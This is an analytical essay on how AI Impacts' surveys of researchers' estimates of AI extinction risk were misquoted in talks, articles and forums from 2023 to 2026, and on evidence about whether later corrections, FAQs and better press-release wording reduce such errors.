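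SMARTmania covers the survey in three sentences. It gives the mean, the median, the number of answers, the response rate, and the months of the survey and its publication, and it describes the outcome as extinction or a permanent, severe weakening of humanity. It sensibly presents the survey as a broader sample alongside Palisade's interviews. Its one inaccuracy is to present the three variants as a single question, an impression the combined figure gives.

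Readers may now confuse the survey's 10% with a similar figure in the news. Days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning in early September, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. (The summary above the article changes this to "this decade", which is a much shorter time.) Hubinger gave a minimum for extinction alone, with a deadline, while the survey's 10% is the median of 1,489 answers that include disempowerment and mostly have no deadline, so a writer who cites either figure as support for the other is comparing different claims.

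In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the older figure. It compared the answers of AI models, which had a median of 10%, with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the general variant in 2023, which had a median of 5%. The paper states the number of respondents correctly and shows how much the researchers disagreed. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, compared with 3.5% to 15.8% for the models. The paper did not use the answers from December 2024, which had a median of 10%, the same as the models' median.

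## Evidence on whether the corrections worked

If the corrections worked, outlets that misquoted the surveys should have amended their articles, later writers should have quoted the results more accurately, or readers should have changed their beliefs. Comparing dated texts would show whether the first two happened. Testing for a change in beliefs requires an experiment, in which researchers could show people a misquotation, give half of them AI Impacts' FAQ to read, and then ask everyone what AI researchers think.

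None of the survey authors and critics quoted so far mentions such an experiment on AI surveys. Somebody may have run one, but the evidence below is a set of examples, not a representative sample. It is also skewed toward failed corrections, because repeated misquotations can be found in published texts, but there is no record when someone reads a correction and quietly drops the claim.

### Articles that stayed the same and posts that changed

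The news articles from January 2024 seem not to have changed. In a June 2026 copy of its article, IFLScience still calls the 5% median the "mean prediction". In a copy from the same month, Gizmodo still reports that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance of a very bad outcome, while Grace and colleagues had written that 48% of them gave at least 5%. Anyone who answered 1% also gave a non-zero chance, so Gizmodo's version makes the optimists sound less worried than they were.

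Scientific American had less to fix, because it had stated the main result correctly. A copy from April 2026 has no correction note. But the article opens by describing headlines from the time, which all gave some version of an unqualified "5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity, and calls that the paper's "sobering finding". It gives the accurate version several paragraphs later.

Counting these articles as failed corrections would be unfair, because there is no sign that anyone asked the outlets to change them. Grace addressed her posts and FAQ to readers in general and named no publication. In contrast, critics took an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report directly to the people who had made it, and the sentence was changed within 12 days.

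The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2023, on the forum LessWrong. In a long post urging readers to act on AI risk, Denreik had cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey as one reason for alarm. A reader, Vladimir Nesov, asked for more care with the result, which he thought might be "the most legible short argument to start paying attention". Denreik revised the sentence twice, striking through the old words but leaving them visible, and added Nesov's summary as a footnote.

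| Version | Claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Median 10% believe that" losing control of AI would cause extinction | confuses a probability with a share of people |
| Second | 48% of those who answered gave "a median 10% chance" | one person's answer has no median |
| Third | 48% gave at least a 10% chance to loss of control leading to extinction or similar disempowerment | the 48% comes from the extremely bad outcome question |
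| Footnote | 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome | none |

Nesov called the third version "weirdly inaccurate" because it had finally become a meaningful sentence but paired the number from one question with the wording of another. The error was small, about three percentage points, since the share of respondents who answered 10% or more on the control variant was slightly over half. The footnote gives the right question, the right share and the 17% response rate.

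Denreik found the question counts in the raw data, and also found that 62 of the 162 people who answered the control variant (38%) had given a probability of 20% or higher. The 38% figure deserved more attention than it got, because it doesn't depend on the many answers at exactly 10%.

Although the conversation corrected one misreading, the counts then helped to spread another, the same one behind Sundin's 4%. The author argued that it was unfair to quote the survey's 17% response rate alongside questions that so few had answered. A reader agreed and described the rest as the 80% who "didn't give an answer to this question", though most of them had never seen it. In a separate discussion of Tegmark's article, a forum user thanked Denreik for the discovery and repeated that only 20% of respondents had answered.

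Another forum author had written that 48% of researchers gave double-digit probabilities to an extremely bad outcome, and also revised the claim after readers pointed out the response rate. The new version begins "In a mid-2022 survey" but still refers to "48% of researchers", so it only implies that the figure describes the people who replied.

The discussion of Tegmark's article also includes a rare case of someone changing their mind. A participant objected that his claim was misleading because only 17% of the invited researchers had responded. Someone else answered that the survey team had taken reasonable steps against bias, and linked to Grace's explanation on Twitter. The first participant replied that they hadn't known about these steps, which made it more likely that the sample was representative. One person in a forum is very little evidence that Grace's explanation worked as intended.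 It also didn't change Tegmark's sentence, which still referred to all AI researchers.

### The claim in use from 2023 to 2026

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% extinction risk became more accurate at one point, though probably not because of a correction. In the talk that made the claim famous, Harris did not limit it to the researchers surveyed or include disempowerment. Fifteen days later, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) attributed the view to "half of those surveyed" and added disempowerment in parentheses after extinction.

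The New York Times essay described the respondents as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had invited people who published at two academic conferences. Like Tegmark a month later, its authors left out human inability to control AI. Because they put "over 700" people in one sentence and "half of those surveyed" in the next, a reader would assume that more than 350 people had given that answer, when about 82 had.

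Sundin's rebuttal came more than six weeks later, and Grace's post of 8 March had not objected to any of this wording. A newspaper editor may have asked for the text of the question, but that is only a guess. The improvement did not last. On 9 May, Sundin quoted the version on Harris's website, in which half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans "will go extinct from their inability to control AI". Harris's careful and careless wordings were therefore in circulation at the same time.

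Writers who relied on one of these versions were mostly as accurate as it was. On 17 April, Stuff (2023), a South African technology magazine, quoted the essay's sentence in full, including "those surveyed" and the parenthesis about disempowerment. It also avoided one of the essay's mistakes by describing the respondents as 700 AI academics and researchers. BroBible worked from the talk and so repeated "50 percent of AI researchers", but the same article attributed the 36% figure about a nuclear-level catastrophe to scientists "who were surveyed". The writer doesn't seem to have consistently distinguished respondents from researchers, and may have copied whatever wording each source used.

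| Date | Where | Who holds the view | Outcome | Survey behind it | Correction alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Harris's talk | AI researchers | extinction | 2022 | no |
| 24 March 2023 | Harari and colleagues | those surveyed | extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | no |
| 17 April 2023 | Stuff | those surveyed | extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | no |
| 25 April 2023 | Tegmark in TIME | AI researchers | extinction | 2022 | no |
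| By 9 May 2023 | Harris's website, quoted by Sundin | AI researchers | extinction | 2022 | no |
| 2023 | Denreik, third version | those who answered | extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | yes, in a footnote |
| October 2026 | line advertising Portfolio's article | AI researchers | extinction or loss of power | 2024 | yes, in the article's note on methods |

The examples include no book and nothing from 2025. Most come from about two months in 2023, and only the last is later than the FAQ, so a before-and-after comparison isn't possible. They show only that some writers kept the survey's own terms from the beginning, and that a professional outlet was still writing "AI researchers" instead of "respondents" in 2026, a year after Grace published her longest explanation.

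Later uses of the survey results are also hard to trace because 10% has become a common number in arguments about AI. When a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off new alarm in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% next to those of better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction caused by AI, and Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%. The L.A. Times article on the same controversy cited no survey.

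NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also cited a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years unless developers introduced more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A single very destructive hurricane can cost that much, so the experts were judging something far milder than extinction, and far sooner than most of AI Impacts' respondents had in mind. NDTV described the threshold properly, but a writer who remembers only "experts" and "10%" could easily attach the number to the wrong survey.

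The news organisation also told readers that "surveys of AI researchers and safety experts" suggest growing concern about catastrophic harm, without naming a survey in that sentence. A claim this vague is nearly impossible to correct, because it contains no number or question to check and is true on some measures.

### Two careful reports and what they still got wrong

Nate Soares has used the survey much better, although he has a strong interest in making the risk sound large. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026, he gave a talk about the book at Harvard, and he and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience before and after. They used the general variant of AI Impacts' question and told the audience to assume that companies developing AI go largely unimpeded.

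*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* prints the original question in full, including the reference to disempowerment, and gives its median, mean and number of respondents (1,321). It uses this question rather than the variant about human inability to control AI, which had a median of 10%. It also warns that researchers' answers could be biased in either direction, since people who appreciate the technical difficulties might give higher numbers, while people who chose to build AI might give lower ones.

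Kestin and Soares mention one source of distortion in their caveats only as a difference between "binned" and free answers. The audience chose from seven ranges, and they coded each answer as the middle of its range. The second range ran from 5% to 20%, so a person who thought the chance was 5%, like AI Impacts' median respondent, would count as 12.5%. This inflates the audience's mean relative to the researchers', though it could explain only a small part of the gap.

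The Harvard study also suggests an inexpensive way to run the missing experiment on corrections. Its researchers asked people the same question before and after the event and matched 89 pairs of answers. Afterward, 29 people had moved to a higher range and six to a lower one, and the mean had risen by about six percentage points. People who had known little about the subject moved most. Someone testing a correction could ask readers what share of AI researchers see a serious risk, show them the FAQ, and ask again. They would also want a comparison group that read something else, because people who have just heard an argument may feel some pressure to answer as if it had convinced them. The Harvard study had no such group.

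The other careful report is about dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods for RAND, a research organisation that advises on public policy. They give the 2023 survey's dates for both HLMI and full automation of labour, and point out the 69-year gap between them. They also warn that framing effects within a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, and advise planners to use forecasts to think through scenarios instead of optimising around one date.

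The warning about framing is in a footnote, and the range it gives is slightly too low for this survey, in which two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced dates 17 years apart. Still, a government reader who reads the footnote will know more about the survey's weaknesses than almost anyone who read about it in the news.

Sarma and colleagues still repeat the oldest misreading of the dates. They write that the estimate for full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption, and the abstract of the journal article they cite refers to occupations becoming "fully automatable". Their explanation makes the 69-year gap between this estimate and the one for high-level machine intelligence look sensible, though Grace had called the difference a framing effect almost nine years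 earlier.

A few of AI Impacts' test readers did think about deployment, so the RAND explanation may be partly right about what people had in mind, but it is still wrong about what the question asked. Sarma and colleagues say that language models did the primary drafting of their text, while researchers directed, revised and checked facts, so outsiders can't tell whether a model or a person introduced the mistake. Either way, people who were taking unusual care over definitions missed it, which I take as a sign of how natural the misreading is.

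### A claim that became more accurate by itself

Tegmark's sentence could be reworded to say that half of *respondents* gave at least a 10% chance to future AI advances causing human extinction *or similar disempowerment*. The reworded claim would be about the general variant, and whether it is true would depend on the year.

The share giving 10% or more was below half in 2022 and 2023 and reached half in the 2024 round. The corrected sentence was therefore slightly too strong when Tegmark's article came out, but was correct by the time AI Impacts published its fourth survey. The combined figure for all three variants in the 2024 round was 51%, which is just as close to the number Harris used on stage.

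A writer who says in late 2026 that half of respondents see at least a 10% risk might be repeating a line from 2023 or might have read the newest results carefully. Readers could tell which only if the writer gave the survey round or the number of answers, and most people who make the claim in passing give neither.

The claim has become safer as a statement about respondents, but not as a statement about *all* AI researchers, because the response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to about 10% in 2024. Half of the respondents gave at least 10%. Without any assumption about non-respondents, that answer can be attributed to roughly one in twelve of the people AI Impacts invited in 2022 and one in twenty in 2024. The 2022 share is scaled up from a random subset.

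The drop from 10% to 5% in headlines may also be misleading as evidence that the corrections worked. The famous line in 2023 was "Half say 10%", while most headlines in January 2024 said 5%. But AI Impacts had just released a new survey and was telling people that the median was 5% or more, so reporters had a new figure to report whether or not Sundin and other critics had persuaded them to drop the old one. If the median on the general variant had been 10% that year, as it was in the next round, the headlines might well have said 10%.

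### Experiments on press releases and corrections

These examples can't show whether a survey team should put its effort into the first announcement or into explanations afterwards, but research in other fields can help answer that question.

In 2019, Adams and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested changes to the first announcement of research. They worked with press offices that were about to send out press releases on health research. Some releases stayed as they were. Others got headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about whether one thing had caused another, or both. The researchers then checked how well the claims in the resulting news stories fitted the evidence.

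Adams and colleagues found a small effect on the news when they compared the groups as assigned. Press officers in all groups had started to write more cautiously during the trial, which made the groups more alike than the design intended. When the researchers instead sorted the releases by their published wording, news stories followed that wording much more closely. This comparison is not randomised, so the result may partly reflect cautious press officers dealing with cautious journalists. The researchers found no sign that careful wording reduced a study's news coverage, a common worry among people who write press releases.

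Much of this should carry over to AI surveys, since reporters covering the 2023 results copied the authors' wording, including its mistakes. The result on coverage suggests that AI Impacts would lose little coverage by writing "at least 5%" and "extinction or similar" everywhere. But the trial tested whether journalists write "causes" or "is linked to". Explaining that 5% is the middle of a list of probabilities is harder, and a reporter can copy "median" without understanding it. Some outlets also relied on New Scientist, so a better press release would have helped them only if New Scientist had copied it accurately.

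For later corrections, the best summary is a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky. They pooled experiments in which people read false information and then a correction, and answered questions that tested whether the false information still affected their thinking. On average it did, though the remaining effect was small. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when time passed before the correction. They worked better when they offered a coherent explanation and when they came from the source of the original error.

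Most of these findings suggest that an FAQ was a poor way to correct the misquotation. Harris and Tegmark were credible to their audiences, the claim had been repeated at conferences and on podcasts by May 2023, and the FAQ came out more than two and a half years after the talk. Grace also wasn't the person who had misquoted the survey. Given these findings, a short correction from Harris would probably have done more good than a long one from Grace. But Grace was the right person to correct the "over 10%" in AI Impacts' own January 2024 post, and that error was easy to explain.

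The experiments usually dealt with statements that were simply false, whereas "half of AI researchers" needs only a few changed words. Readers may accept "half of those who replied" more easily than being told to forget the whole claim. But the experimenters showed the correction to everyone in the correction groups, and hardly anybody who watched a talk in 2023 will have gone on to read a post about survey methods in 2025. The meta-analysis measures how far a correction persuades the people who read it, but not how many people will do so.

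A hypothetical example shows why a correction's reach matters. If 10,000 people read a misquotation, 300 of them later find an FAQ, and it changes the minds of two-thirds of those 300, the FAQ has helped 200 people. If clearer wording in the first announcement had led one article in twenty to report the result correctly, 500 people would never have picked up the mistake, assuming every article had the same number of readers. To do as well, the FAQ would have to reach 750 of the 10,000, or 7.5%, and nothing suggests that a methods post reaches close to that share of a popular talk's audience.

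An FAQ can still be worth writing for the few people who use the survey professionally, such as reviewers, other survey teams and journalists preparing a long article, because others copy what they write. The London team, for instance, read Grace's FAQ and recommended it.

The FAQ has a sentence that would have corrected most of the headlines from January 2024. In explaining how many people answered each question, AI Impacts says that the median view among thousands of researchers puts at least a 5% chance on "extinction or similar" from advanced AI. This wording makes clear that the figure is a median and a minimum, and that it covers outcomes less severe than extinction. It omits only that the figure describes the researchers who replied. Grace wrote the sentence to explain question counts, not as wording for journalists, and it appeared almost 22 months after the headlines.
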